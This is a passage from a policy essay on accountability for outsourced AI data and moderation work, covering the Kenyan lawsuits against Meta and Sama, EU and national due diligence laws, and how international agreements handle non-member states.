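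These were software jobs, and the employer dealt directly with the person it thought it was hiring. A developer that buys data work through a vendor and an outsourcing company has to trust both companies' identity checks. Rules based on nationality, like the American order in June 2026 that barred foreigners from two Anthropic models, are only as reliable as those checks.

### The Kenyan cases against Meta

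Workers in Kenya have most thoroughly tested whether a company must answer for working conditions at its contractors. In May 2022 Daniel Motaung, a South African who had moderated Facebook posts for Sama in Nairobi, sued both Sama and Meta. He alleged irregular pay, poor psychological support and dismissal for trying to form a union. He also alleged that misleading job advertisements had led people to take work they would not have chosen, which his lawyers called forced labour. Sama called the allegations "inaccurate and disappointing", according to the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre.

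Meta replied that Kenyan courts had no authority over it because it was incorporated in the United States and Ireland. In February 2023 Justice Jacob Gakeri kept the company in the case. According to Nothias, a scholar at New York University, the judge did so partly because Meta offers its products to Kenyans and earns advertising revenue from them.

By then Sama was closing the moderation centre. More than 180 moderators who were losing their jobs sued in March 2023. They claimed that the dismissals were unlawful and that Meta had told its new contractor, Majorel, not to hire them. Meta again denied that it was their employer. A judge provisionally disagreed, calling Meta the "true employer", partly because the moderators used Facebook's own software. In June 2023 the court ordered Meta to provide psychiatric care and Sama to keep paying salaries. Mediation under a former chief justice failed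 that autumn, and in December the court refused to hold Meta in contempt.

In September 2024 the Court of Appeal ruled that Meta could stand trial in Kenya in both cases. TRT World's *Meta can be sued over poor working conditions* notes that the same judges rejected the order to suspend the dismissals and keep paying the moderators, which left the workers without that income while they pursued their case.

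The proceedings have moved slowly since. Justice Nduma Nderi was due to give rulings on 12 February 2026 but postponed them, according to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026). allAfrica later reported that the court had ordered a Meta director to appear for cross-examination on a statement made for the company. The moderators' case was in court again on 19 October 2026, and their claims were still unproven, according to Radio Generation's *184 former Facebook moderators take Meta labour dispute to court*. More than four years after Motaung sued, the courts had ruled several times on jurisdiction and procedure but not on the allegations. Another 30 former moderators have sued for 3.6 billion shillings, or 120 million each, according to Muthoni's *30 ex-Meta moderators sue for Sh3.6bn over trauma, exploitation claims*.

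In November 2026 Sama told its creditors that it was winding down and selling its assets, and blamed the lawsuits (Perrigo, 2026, *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*). Moderators who win a judgment against Sama may have to compete with its other creditors for whatever is left. Whether Meta is liable therefore matters in practice as well as in principle, because Meta may soon be the only defendant with the money to pay.

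A separate case concerns how well the moderation worked. In December 2022 two Ethiopians and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation, sued Meta for allegedly amplifying hate speech during the war in Tigray. Men had shot one petitioner's father, a chemistry professor, after Facebook posts attacked him. The petitioners want a $1.6 billion fund for victims and enough moderators who know the relevant languages. In April 2025 the High Court refused to dismiss the case. *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia* (Gathimba, 2026) explains that the court based its jurisdiction on the review centre that was operating in Nairobi when the petitioners filed. Sama stopped that work three months after the filing. Moving the work removes this basis for jurisdiction, but not the one Justice Gakeri relied on, which was Meta's sales to Kenyans.

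### How the work moved and the law followed

Majorel took over Meta's content moderation contract in Nairobi in 2023, and a media investigation later found that the work had moved to Ghana, according to SOMO's *Kenya*. Mercy Mutemi, a lawyer for the moderators, told SOMO that other governments had seen what happened and were now afraid to hold Meta to account. The evidence that the lawsuits caused the move is circumstantial, since Meta has not said so and also moves contracts for other reasons. But a government that wants to keep such jobs has to consider the risk that lawsuits will drive them away.

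In November 2024, less than two months after the Court of Appeal's ruling, Kenya's government published a bill that would make an outsourcing company "responsible for any claim raised by an employee" and bar it from arguing that somebody else had benefited from the work. The next month President William Ruto told a public meeting that Sama had complained to him about its troubles in court and had been about to move most of its operations to Uganda. He said that the law had changed and that the company would face no more lawsuits, although parliament had not yet passed the bill.

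SOMO concludes that workers could in future sue Sama but not Meta, which goes slightly further than the quoted words. They stop the outsourcing company from blaming its client but do not expressly free the client, so a court that found Meta to be the "true employer" might still hold both liable. The lobbying suggests that both sides expected the bill to protect client companies. Business Day's *Inside Kenya’s hidden deals with Big Tech* (2026) reports that business groups wanted responsibility to stay largely with the outsourcing company, while workers wanted it to reach any company that controls or benefits from their work. Meta has denied asking for the bill.

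The government also argues that the bill would recognise remote workers as employees. That could help people who now have no labour protection. In July, allAfrica reported that the majority leader in the National Assembly had told members that the existing law assumed a contract and a physical office. Two workers' organisations replied that the bill still favoured investors and left outsourced workers without clear recourse. According to The Standard's *How a new bill could deny gig workers employee protections*, the High Court dismissed a challenge to the bill by 36 digital workers in June because it was not yet law. The National Assembly passed the bill on 19 August 2026, and by late September it was awaiting the president's signature.

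If the president signs the bill, it will direct workers' claims to outsourcing companies just as the best-known of them is going into liquidation. Existing cases should be able to continue, because laws do not normally apply to events before they take effect, but later moderators might find that the company they may sue has no assets left.

Some proposals in Kenya would tighten the rules. Radio Generation describes one for locally written standards on safety and fair treatment for AI and outsourcing companies. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) reports that the Oversight Lab, Mutemi's organisation, called in November for compensation, investigations and tighter regulation of outsourcing. If one country adopts strict rules, however, a client can send the next batch of clips to another. Due diligence laws in the clients' own countries are meant to address this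 by applying to the company wherever it sends the work.

### The case for the work

The strongest argument for outsourced data work is that the workers' other options are worse. Most of the workers are between 20 and 35, many have degrees, and they often live in countries with high youth unemployment. Sama has said that it paid four times the local minimum wage, and Sama and Majorel have together employed more than 3,000 Kenyans. When Meta ended its contract with Sama, the immediate harm to Sama's staff was the loss of jobs that critics had called exploitative. Sama's late founder, Leila Janah, argued that wages should stay near local levels because much higher pay would distort the local labour market.

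Sama's figure may be accurate and the workers could still have a grievance. Kenya's minimum wage is low, and a person could earn several times as much and still receive a sixth of what the client pays. The comparison also fits some jobs better than others. In 2025, people in the Philippines who labelled data through Scale AI for Google's self-driving car business reported earning less than the legal minimum, without health insurance or paid leave. Scale AI says its safeguards keep earnings at or above the minimum. Janah's point about distortion is a reason not to pay San Francisco wages in Nairobi, but paying $4 an hour instead of $2 for a few thousand jobs would hardly upset the economy of a city of several million people.

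A worker's decision to take a job is also less informative when the employer controls what she knows about it. Some moderators say they did not learn from the advertisements what they would be watching, and people who had moved to Kenya for the job could lose their work permits if they lost it. They accepted the wage, which shows that it was better than what they had at home, but this is weaker evidence that they accepted the videos. Confidentiality agreements made it harder for the next applicant to learn what the work involved.

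The economic argument is also about wages, and several of the complaints would cost little to fix. Telling applicants what the job involves, letting them describe their own health to a doctor or a regulator, and naming the company responsible for their grievances would add almost nothing to the price of a labelled clip. Counselling and longer breaks from violent material would add more. If a client would leave a country over the cheaper changes, the host government would have gained little from the work beyond the jobs.

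## Responsibility for workers outside the regime

Kenyan law determines what an outsourcing company in Nairobi owes its staff, but it does not settle whether the countries that use their work also owe them something. A European regulator may depend on people in Nairobi to label scans accurately or remove illegal videos, but those people cannot vote for the legislators who wrote its rules. Philosophers were debating what is owed to people in this position long before data work existed, but most laws that hold companies responsible for workers abroad are less than ten years old.

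### Work that citizens will not do

Thomas More's *Utopia* (1516) describes a fictional island whose citizens own everything in common and work only six hours a day. They hate war and leave as much of the fighting as they can to hired foreigners, mostly Zapoletes, a poor and warlike mountain people. The Utopians pay them very well and do not care how many die, because they think the world would be better without the Zapoletes.

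Bondmen do the unpleasant work in Utopia. Citizens may not slaughter cattle, because the Utopians believe that killing animals gradually destroys compassion. Bondmen do it outside the towns and wash the meat before it goes to market. Some bondmen are Utopian criminals, and others are foreigners condemned to death abroad, whom the Utopians bought cheaply. Poor labourers from other countries also asked to be bondmen because it was better than their life at home. These labourers work a little harder than citizens, live almost as well, and may leave when they like with a parting gift.

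Content moderators have much in common with the bondmen who do the slaughtering in More's *Utopia*. Facebook's users see few killings because people in places like Nairobi have watched the footage and taken it down. More's traveller never asks what the slaughtering does to the bondmen, although the Utopians' own theory implies that it ruins them. More may have wanted readers to notice this omission. The traveller's surname, Hythloday, is Greek for something like "pedlar of nonsense", and the narrator, also called More, privately thinks many of the island's customs are absurd.

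A defender of the island could reply that every society divides up its unpleasant work, and that pathologists and police officers also see terrible things for a wage. This is a good answer for the poor labourers, who knew what they were choosing and could go home, but not for the convicts. It only partly fits moderators who say they found out what the job involved after moving to Kenya for it. The moderators also have no vote in the countries whose platforms they moderate, whereas a pathologist can vote for a government that promises better mortuaries.

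### Guest workers

The political theorist Michael Walzer's discussion of guest workers in *Spheres of Justice* (1983) centers on the vote. After the Second World War, West Germany, Switzerland and other rich European countries brought in workers on temporary permits to do jobs that their citizens avoided. A guest worker who lost the job could lose the right to stay. Walzer compared such a country to a family with live-in servants, and called its citizens' rule over the guests a form of tyranny. He argued that a democracy must give an equal say in its decisions to everyone who lives in its territory, works in its economy and is subject to its law. He thought a democracy does not have to admit foreign workers, but must offer those it admits a way to become citizens.

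Requiring governments to offer citizenship to the foreign workers they admit could leave some workers worse off. A government may admit fewer people under that rule, and those it turns away might have preferred to come as guest workers. In *The Price of Rights* (2013), Martin Ruhs compared more than 100 labour migration programmes in 46 countries and found that the more open ones tended to restrict some of the migrants' rights more.

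Walzer's principle also depends on where the worker lives. If Ireland admits a Kenyan to moderate videos in Dublin, it must eventually let her become a citizen. If the company sends the same videos to her in Nairobi, she has no such claim, so the easiest way to comply with the principle is to move the work abroad. Walzer also thought that people should help strangers in urgent need when doing so is not a great burden. But that duty is owed to strangers in general, and a moderator's complaint is based on the work she has done for the people she is asking for help.

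### Responsibility through connection

Iris Marion Young's *Responsibility and Global Justice* (2006) deals with work across borders, using clothing sewn in sweatshops as its main example. Lawyers usually look for the person whose act caused a harm, such as a factory owner who locked a fire exit. Young, a political theorist, called this the liability model and thought it necessary, but it does not explain why so many factory owners behave alike. Brands demand low prices, shoppers like cheap clothes, and governments compete for orders. Under Young's *social connection model*, everyone whose actions contribute to an unjust process shares a responsibility to change it, wherever they live. They meet that responsibility by acting together, and Young did not want to blame them for having taken part.

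Young decided who should do most by considering how much power people have over the process, how much they gain from it, how much they want it to change, and how well they can organise. A developer that sets the price and deadline for labelling should therefore do far more than someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe. The labellers share the responsibility because they have the strongest interest in change.

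Martha Nussbaum, who wrote the foreword to Young's posthumous *Responsibility for Justice* (2011), objected to separating responsibility from blame. If people ought to act this year and do nothing, by next year they have a past failure to answer for. Without blame, they could postpone their duty indefinitely. Nussbaum's objection is convincing, and it matters for the law. A court needs a named party and a past failure before it can award compensation, so Young's model alone leaves a labeller with nobody to sue.

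### Who should help to make the rules

Labellers might also claim a say in the rules. Robert Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) defends the principle that everyone whose interests a decision affects should share in making it. This is hard to apply because who is affected depends on the decision, and the decision depends on who can vote. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. He accepts that this could mean giving nearly everyone in the world a vote on nearly everything. Failing that, he thinks states could at least compensate the outsiders they harm.

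If everyone affected by a law had a say in it, a country could hardly govern itself, since a Dutch tax on data centres might affect wages in Nairobi and electricity prices in Germany. Many democratic theorists therefore prefer the narrower *all-subjected principle*, which gives a say only to people who have to obey the law. The EU AI Act may affect a data labeller in Nairobi, because a developer that has to document the quality of its data may raise her accuracy target. But she does not have to obey the Act, so under this principle she has no claim to a vote on it.

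Even the narrower principle can include many foreigners. Arash Abizadeh argued in *Democratic Theory and Border Coercion* (2008) that a state which controls its borders by force subjects foreigners to its power and therefore owes them a say in how it does so. A moderator in Nairobi needs a permit from Ireland to do the same job in Dublin, where Irish labour law would apply. On Abizadeh's view, she has a claim to be heard on Ireland's permit policy. David Miller replied in 2010 that keeping people out of one place does not coerce them, because it closes one option and leaves the others open. That is persuasive when the remaining options are good, but a moderator with few other job options may have a stronger complaint.

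In 2016, Goodin pointed out that states increasingly apply their laws to foreigners abroad, so the all-subjected principle also extends far beyond a country's own voters. A Taiwanese chip factory that must get an American licence is in practice subject to American law, but its owners and staff have no vote in the United States.

One demand, more modest than a vote in the European Union, is that Kenyan labellers should be able to complain to someone with power over the buyer of their work and get an answer. Due diligence laws are governments' main attempt to provide that.

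### The EU due diligence directive

A *due diligence law* requires a company to look for and act on harm in its supply chain, including abroad. The state regulates a company within its jurisdiction, and that company can use its contracts to change what its suppliers do, so the state does not need an inspector in Nairobi.

The European Union adopted its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive in 2024, then cut it back before any company had to comply. Lobbying by European and American companies, especially in the fossil fuel industry, contributed to the cuts, according to Human Rights Watch's *Robust Guidelines for EU Companies Vital to Accountability Law* (2026). The original directive covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2026/470* (2026) raised those thresholds to 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion.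 For companies from outside the EU, only turnover within the EU counts, and DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive* (2026) gives the threshold as €1.5 billion. Member states have until 26 July 2028 to write the directive into national law, and companies must comply from 26 July 2029, according to EAPIL's *EU Adopts Directive Amending the Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive* (2026).

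The directive covers services as well as goods. Johnston (2025), in *Human Rights in the AI Supply Chain*, points out that it refers to the activities of suppliers related to "the provision of services", including developing the service. So data work counts. Suppose a large European carmaker buys labelled pictures of roads from a vendor, which gets the work done by an outsourcing company in Nairobi. The carmaker would have to take these steps:

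1. It looks for the parts of its business and supply chain where harm is most likely and most severe, using only information reasonably available to it. As a rule it does not question its suppliers at this stage, but newspaper reports about data work in Nairobi could be enough to identify the risk.
2. It investigates those areas in depth. If several are equally serious, it may start with its direct suppliers, which here means the vendor and not the outsourcing company. It can ask a supplier with fewer than 5,000 employees for information only if it cannot reasonably get it elsewhere.
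3. It acts on what it finds, dealing with the worst harm first, and provides a way for people to complain.
4. If a supplier is linked to severe harm and everything else has failed, it suspends the relationship as a last resort and keeps working with the supplier towards a solution.

The carmaker would not break the rules merely by missing a harm if it had taken appropriate steps to look for one. This limit is reasonable, but it makes the first step of that search very important. A company that finds no reports about its labellers may never ask about them, and the labellers' confidentiality agreements make such reports less likely.

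National regulators will enforce the directive, and member states must cap fines at 3% of a company's worldwide turnover. The 2026 amendment hurt workers more than regulators because it removed the common EU rule on when victims could claim damages. National law now determines whether a company is liable, but victims must be able to get full compensation if it is.

Member states also no longer have to apply their due diligence rules when foreign law governs a claim. European courts usually apply the law of the country where the harm occurred, so a judge in Paris might apply Kenyan law to a moderator's claim. If Kenya's president signs the outsourcing bill, its protection for client companies could then apply in the French case, unless France chose to make its own rules override it.

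The amendment also stops member states from adding general due diligence duties in the main areas the directive covers. They may still write rules for specific products, services or situations. A government could probably require breaks and counselling for people who label violent images, but not impose wider due diligence duties on the whole technology industry.

The European Commission must publish guidelines for companies by July 2027. Human Rights Watch complained that the Commission allowed only nine weeks for comments and set strict word limits. Many of the people the complaints procedures are meant for may not know about them. GIZ's *Fragmented Responsibility* (2026) reports that participants in its regional consultations, including labour organisers, knew little about the directive.

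### German, French and forced labour rules

Germany's supply chain act has applied since 2023. It now covers companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany, including foreign companies with a branch there. They must analyse risks every year among their own staff and direct suppliers, and must look further down the chain only if they have specific indications that somebody may have broken the rules. If a developer buys labels through a vendor, the outsourcing company that employs the labellers is an indirect supplier, so the developer doesn't have to analyse risks there until it has such indications. A labeller abroad can complain to the German regulator, but the act itself gives her no claim for damages.

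The German act may become weaker. The amended EU directive lets member states adjust older national laws to match it, so Germany could raise the act's threshold to 5,000 employees. In September 2025 the German cabinet had already backed a bill to drop the annual reports and reserve fines for serious breaches.

France's 2017 duty of vigilance law applies to companies based in France that have at least 5,000 employees there or 10,000 worldwide, counting subsidiaries. They must publish and carry out a plan to prevent serious harm in their subsidiaries and among suppliers with which they have an established relationship. Workers and campaign groups can ask a French court to make a company improve its plan, and victims can claim damages.

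The French law suits data work at Teleperformance unusually well, because the outsourcing company has its headquarters in Paris and employs moderators through its own subsidiaries. In 2019 the union federation UNI Global Union and the legal group Sherpa formally warned the company that its plan under the law did too little for workers abroad. In December 2022 Teleperformance signed a worldwide agreement with UNI on the right to organise. The law was probably only part of the reason, since Colombia's government had also opened an investigation into the company.

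From 14 December 2027, the EU will also ban products made with forced labour, under *Regulation (EU) 2024/3015* (2024). Heber's *Update on the EU Forced Labour Regulation* (2026) notes that the ban applies to companies of any size. If the suspected forced labour took place outside the EU, the Commission investigates, and the company has 30 working days to answer a request for information. Slaughter and May's *European Commission publishes guidelines for the Forced Labour Regulation* (2026) reports that the Commission's guidelines cover minerals but exclude services, even those connected with selling a product.

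The regulation would therefore cover the minerals in an AI chip, but probably not the labelling behind a model that runs on it. A former Facebook moderator's lawsuit in Kenya includes an allegation of forced labour, but even if he proved it, the ban would probably not apply because moderation is a service. Labelling done for the software inside a physical product, such as smart glasses, is harder to classify. The guidelines' examples of services are transport, warehousing and logistics, which mostly come after a product is made, whereas labelling helps to make it. American rules have the same gap. Johnston notes that the federal ban on importing things made with forced labour applies to goods, and that a Californian law on slavery in supply chains applies to "tangible goods".

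| Law | Who must comply | Data work abroad | Consequences of a breach | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU due diligence directive | EU companies with over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion turnover, and others with over €1.5 billion turnover in the EU | Covered | Fines capped at 3% of worldwide turnover; damages depend on national law | July 2029 |
| German supply chain act | Companies with 1,000 employees in Germany | Covered at direct suppliers; further down only after signs of a breach | Fines of up to €8 million or 2% of worldwide turnover; exclusion from public contracts | 2023 |
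| French duty of vigilance | French companies with 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide | Covered in subsidiaries and established suppliers | Court orders and damages | 2017 |
| EU forced labour ban | Anyone selling a product in the EU or exporting one from it | Probably not covered | Removal of the product from the market | December 2027 |

### Platform workers

Due diligence laws cover freelance labellers only as part of a buyer's supply chain. The EU's platform work directive gives freelancers rights of their own. Member states had to write it into national law by 2 December 2026. If a platform directs and controls people's work, the law must presume that they are employees unless the platform proves otherwise. A human must also make any decision to close a worker's account.

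The directive applies only to work performed in the EU, wherever the platform has its headquarters. Two people might label the same photographs for the same European platform, one in Lisbon and the other in Nairobi. If the platform's software blocks both accounts, the worker in Lisbon can insist that a person make the decision, and may be entitled to the minimum wage and paid leave. The worker in Nairobi can rely only on the platform's terms and Kenyan law. The directive also does little for the staff of ordinary outsourcing companies, who are already employees.

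The International Labour Organization, the United Nations agency for labour standards, could extend such protection beyond Europe. In June 2025 its annual conference decided to prepare a convention and a non-binding recommendation on platform work, and scheduled the final negotiations for June 2026. The delegates wanted the convention to cover workers whether or not they are legally employees, which would help labellers classed as contractors. But a convention binds only the states that ratify it, and a government competing for data work may see a reason to wait until its rivals ratify.

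### Whether AI companies are covered and comply

Johnston, then a law student at Harvard, examined which AI companies these laws reach. Google and Microsoft were clearly large enough for both the EU directive and the German act, with about 2,500 and 3,000 employees in Germany respectively. OpenAI and Anthropic had too few employees in Germany for the German act. They also seemed to fall outside Norway's Transparency Act, which has a much lower size threshold but covers foreign companies only if they are liable for tax in Norway. This gap is serious because the Norwegian act gives anyone the right to ask a company how it deals with harm in its supply chain and to get an answer within three weeks.

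Johnston expected the EU directive to cover OpenAI and Anthropic soon, but based this on the old threshold of €450 million in EU sales. The new threshold is more than three times as high. To meet it at its June 2025 revenue rate of $10 billion a year, OpenAI would have needed about a sixth of its sales to come from the EU. Anthropic had forecast revenue of up to $34.5 billion in 2027, and at that level about 5% of sales would be enough. Both companies could well be covered by 2029.

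An exempt developer may still have customers who are not exempt. The German insurer Allianz gives its staff a version of ChatGPT, and Volkswagen has built ChatGPT into its cars. Johnston argues that such companies may have to examine OpenAI's supply chain as part of their own. In practice they would rarely ask about labellers. The outsourcing company is several contracts away from Allianz, and an insurer looking for its most serious risks would probably find others first.

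Johnston also compared what the developers published with what the laws require. Microsoft and Google issued annual reports on their supply chains, and Microsoft explicitly measured itself against the German and Norwegian laws. OpenAI had a code of conduct for suppliers but published no useful figures on whether suppliers followed it. Anthropic had no supplier code that Johnston could easily find. This is only limited evidence against OpenAI and Anthropic, because the EU duties had not begun and possibly neither company met even the old threshold. The comparison also relied on public documents, which can overstate or understate what a company does for its suppliers' workers.

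### Obtaining records through data protection law

A labeller who wants to complain needs evidence, but her employer may have her contract on file when she has no copy herself. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right to a copy of the personal data an organisation holds about them. The organisation normally has a month to reply, or three months in complicated cases. In *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions*, Tighanimine, Pidoux and colleagues (2026) tested whether moderators in Africa could use this right against their former employers.

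Five moderators took part as fellow researchers. Three in Kenya had worked for Teleperformance, and two in Nigeria had worked for Sama, which has an office in the Netherlands. They listed the data they knew the companies had collected, then asked each company to confirm that it held data about them. Once a company confirmed this, they sent it a detailed request, followed by up to three reminders. The process lasted from November 2024 to March 2025.

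Both companies first replied that Kenyan law applied, not the European regulation. After the moderators pointed to the companies' European operations, both handed over some records. Teleperformance made its former staff use an online form, sent one a broken link, and offered payslips through accounts that two could no longer open. Sama sent much fuller files, though one confidentiality agreement was missing a page and the moderator had to ask again. In all, the five moderators obtained three employment contracts, a letter of appointment and two confidentiality agreements. One of the Teleperformance moderators never received a contract.

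Two of the Teleperformance documents described the moderators as customer service representatives. A Sama description of the job never used the words "content moderation" and did not mention disturbing material. One Sama worker's contract was renewed a year at a time and then for a single week. Teleperformance paid 30,000 or 36,000 shillings a month, about $230 or $280, and bonuses of up to 20% depended on targets the contracts did not state. Sama's confidentiality agreements covered information about employees, lasted five years after they left, and let the company seek a court order to silence them.

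Workers can make similar complaints in interviews, but an employer cannot easily dismiss its own contract as exaggeration. Five people who had already spoken publicly are too few to show how common such terms are, and Tighanimine and colleagues do not claim otherwise. Two companies gave way after some argument, but no court or regulator ruled that they had to, so the legal result is less certain than the practical one.

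For a company with an office in the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data handled in the context of that office's activities. This is narrower than the scope described by Tighanimine and colleagues, who say the regulation covers any organisation that moves personal data into or out of the EU. A company could argue that a Kenyan subsidiary's staff files are unrelated to the activities of its offices in Paris or the Netherlands. Workers whose employer has no European office would have an even weaker claim. Kenya's own data protection law also gives people a right to see their data, so the main advantage of the European route is the threat of a large fine against the parent company.

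### Whether such laws drive buyers away

Critics say that due diligence laws hurt the people they are meant to help, because a company that must answer for conditions in a poor country will buy elsewhere. A 2010 American law made listed companies report whether certain minerals in their products came from the Democratic Republic of Congo or its neighbours, where armed groups controlled some mines, and many buyers then avoided the region. In *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (2016), Parker, Foltz and Elsea found that infant deaths more than doubled in villages near the affected mines, and suggested that mothers had less money for health care. Congo's government had also suspended mining in the area for several months, so the American law was not the only cause.

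Pressure on buyers has worked better elsewhere. In *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (2010), Harrison and Scorse studied Indonesian factories that campaigners targeted in the 1990s because they supplied brands such as Nike. Wages at these factories rose sharply. Profits fell and some small factories closed, but the study found no significant loss of jobs overall. After the Rana Plaza factory collapse killed more than 1,100 people in Bangladesh in 2013, many brands signed a binding agreement on factory safety. Bangladesh's clothing exports then grew from about $22 billion in 2012–13 to about $34 billion in 2018–19. Campaigns and contracts brought about these changes, not due diligence laws, so the two cases show only that closer scrutiny need not drive buyers away.

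Clothing brands could not quickly replace Bangladesh's thousands of factories, whereas tin buyers could easily switch to another country. Data work is closer to tin, since a developer can move its labelling within weeks. But a developer that moved the work from Kenya to Ghana would still have duties under the EU directive, so it has a reason to choose suppliers that can document decent conditions. Some of these suppliers will be in richer countries, and many will be large companies that can afford the paperwork, so small local outsourcing companies are most at risk of losing business.

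A buyer that leaves one supplier may also move the work to another with similar conditions. In *Labor Power and the Role of Subcontracting in the AI Economy*, Ahmad (2026) describes how the outsourcing company Cognizant stopped moderating content for Meta in 2020, partly because of bad publicity about its site in Arizona. Most of its moderators in Hyderabad, India, moved to another large contractor. According to Ahmad, such transfers rarely improve conditions, because the new employer usually keeps the same surveillance and low pay.

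Johnston mentions a different risk, that companies might stop using people to sort harmful material and let more of it reach users. A due diligence law does not require companies to do this, because they can reduce the harm to moderators and still have people do the work.

There is little evidence from data work itself, because the EU duties do not begin until 2029 and the German act covers few AI developers. The amended directive discourages buyers from leaving suddenly by making suspension a last resort, but it does not oblige them to renew a contract. A company worried about its labellers can let the contract run out before it has to investigate. When Meta dropped Sama, a rule requiring buyers to give long notice and make sure workers get their final pay would have helped the staff more than another risk assessment.

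## Agreements that leave some suppliers out

Because each country makes its own rules, a developer can move its labelling from Kenya to Ghana, or its training from London to Virginia. Common rules would remove much of the reason to move. But some states would probably not join an agreement, and some of these *non-parties* would supply things the members need or depend on the members' products.

### How supply changes leakage

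Suppose the members of an agreement cut the compute they use to train large models by 20 units a year. Some developers move to non-member countries, where use grows by 5 units more than it otherwise would have. Leakage is 5 divided by 20, or 25%, and the world total falls by 15 units.

The non-parties may make the members' chips. In that case, when the members buy fewer, the factories have spare capacity and cut their prices to fill it. If developers in other non-parties buy 12 units, leakage rises to 60%. The members can't forbid these sales, and if they press the factories too hard, they may lose the chips they still need for permitted uses.

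The result is very different if the members make the non-parties' chips, because they can refuse to sell more of them. Developers who move abroad would find little computing power to rent, and the non-parties might get only 1 extra unit from the chips they already have. If the members stopped all sales for several years, those chips would wear out or become outdated, and the use of computing power outside the agreement might drop 4 units below its normal level. Leakage would then be negative, because the world total would fall by more than the members' own cut.

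| Who makes the chips | Members | Non-parties | Leakage | World total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides can buy freely | −20 | +5 | 25% | −15 |
| Non-parties make the members' chips | −20 | +12 | 60% | −8 |
| Members make the non-parties' chips, first year | −20 | +1 | 5% | −19 |
| The same, after several years without sales | −20 | −4 | −20% | −24 |

Countries in the AI chip supply chain depend on each other. Taiwan makes nearly all the leading AI chips, but its main chipmaker, TSMC, needs Dutch machines and American software. If the United States and the Netherlands joined an agreement and Taiwan did not, the members would rely on a non-member for their chips, but they could stop it from making them by withholding the machines and software.

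Leakage percentages suit harms that add up, such as copied photographs. They are less useful if the danger comes from a single system, as a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute assumes. The institute is an American group that fears advanced AI could kill everyone. In the paper presenting the treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) estimate that an American pause might gain about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A joint American and Chinese pause that nobody enforced elsewhere would probably last a couple of years before the next developer arrived. If the 5 units that leaked were one company's training run, the members would have gained little more than a delay.

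### What earlier agreements did about non-parties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, at first mainly the CFCs in refrigerators and spray cans. The United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP) hosts the treaty and publishes its current trade rules, in *Article 4*, as well as the 1987 wording. Members had to stop importing the first group of chemicals from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting them to non-members in 1993. They also had to list products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those products from non-members, though a member could object to the list. In the 1987 wording, the export ban applied only to exports by developing countries that had joined on a slower timetable, but members later extended it to everyone.

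The members' meeting may exempt a non-party from the trade bans if it finds that the state fully complies with the protocol's limits and trade rules, and the state has submitted data to show this. UNEP lists a 1992 decision that applied this exemption to Colombia, which joined the protocol the following year.

Every member of the United Nations has since joined the protocol, partly because of its trade rules. South Korea was building up its own CFC industry, but it joined in 1992 after its car and refrigerator exporters faced the prospect of losing markets. China and India stayed out until the members agreed in 1990 to a fund that would pay developing countries' costs of switching to substitutes. It also helped that the protocol covered most of the market from the start, since it could not take effect until states with two-thirds of world consumption had ratified it, and that chemical companies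 soon had substitutes to sell.

Customs officers could test containers of the chemicals that the Montreal Protocol restricted, but AI services do not arrive in containers. The closest thing in the protocol to an AI service is a product made with CFCs but not containing any, such as a circuit board cleaned with them. Article 4 told members to consider banning these products as well, but in 1993 they decided that this was not feasible because nobody could tell such a board from any other. Regulators would face the same difficulty with a car whose engineers used a foreign model to design its brakes.

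In 1974 India tested a nuclear device using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. The main exporting countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Since 1992 its members have agreed not to sell reactors or fuel to a state not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state unless it accepts *full-scope safeguards*, which require it to let international inspectors check all its nuclear material, including material it produced itself or bought elsewhere.

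The condition probably influenced Argentina and Brazil. Germany, a major supplier to both, announced in 1990 that it would require full-scope safeguards for new contracts, and the two countries accepted such safeguards the next year. But both had recently replaced military governments with elected ones and were ending their rivalry, so the suppliers had an easier task than usual.

India refused full-scope safeguards and built its own reactors, but by 2008 a uranium shortage meant they were running well below capacity. That year the Nuclear Suppliers Group exempted India from the condition, at American urging, after India agreed to open more of its civilian reactors to inspectors while keeping its weapons programme closed. More than thirty years of pressure had given inspectors partial access but had not stopped the weapons programme. China has meanwhile built reactors in Pakistan, which also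 refuses full-scope safeguards. China argues that it had promised the reactors before it joined the group.

A reactor stays where the supplier built it and needs fuel for decades, so inspectors have time and suppliers have repeated leverage. AI chips need only electricity, and a developer can copy a finished model to another country in minutes. A safeguards condition for AI would therefore have to cover how a buyer uses its chips from the first day, before the supplier loses most of its influence.

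The economist William Nordhaus proposed a broader penalty in *Climate Clubs* (2015). Members would charge at least an agreed price for carbon emissions at home and put a uniform tariff on all goods from countries outside the club. Nordhaus simulated 15 regions, each of which joined only if it gained from membership. Without a tariff, no club that cut emissions substantially held together. At a modest carbon price, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in nearly every region, but the club became much harder to hold together as the carbon price rose.

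Nobody has tried Nordhaus's general tariff, so the evidence for it comes from a model. The nearest real example is the EU's border charge on the emissions from making imported steel, cement and some other goods, which importers have owed since January 2026. The EU subtracts any carbon price the maker has already paid at home, which resembles the Montreal exemption. Turkey, which sells much steel and cement to the EU, passed a law in 2025 to set up its own carbon market, partly in response. But the EU's charge applies only to a few goods, and a general tariff would invite retaliation against all the members' exports. An AI club that put tariffs on imports from Taiwan would also be taxing the chips its own members buy.

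### Certifying jurisdictions

The most detailed proposal for a regime of this type for commercial AI is by Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*. They would set up an International AI Organization to certify countries, leaving each country to regulate its own companies. It would work in four steps:

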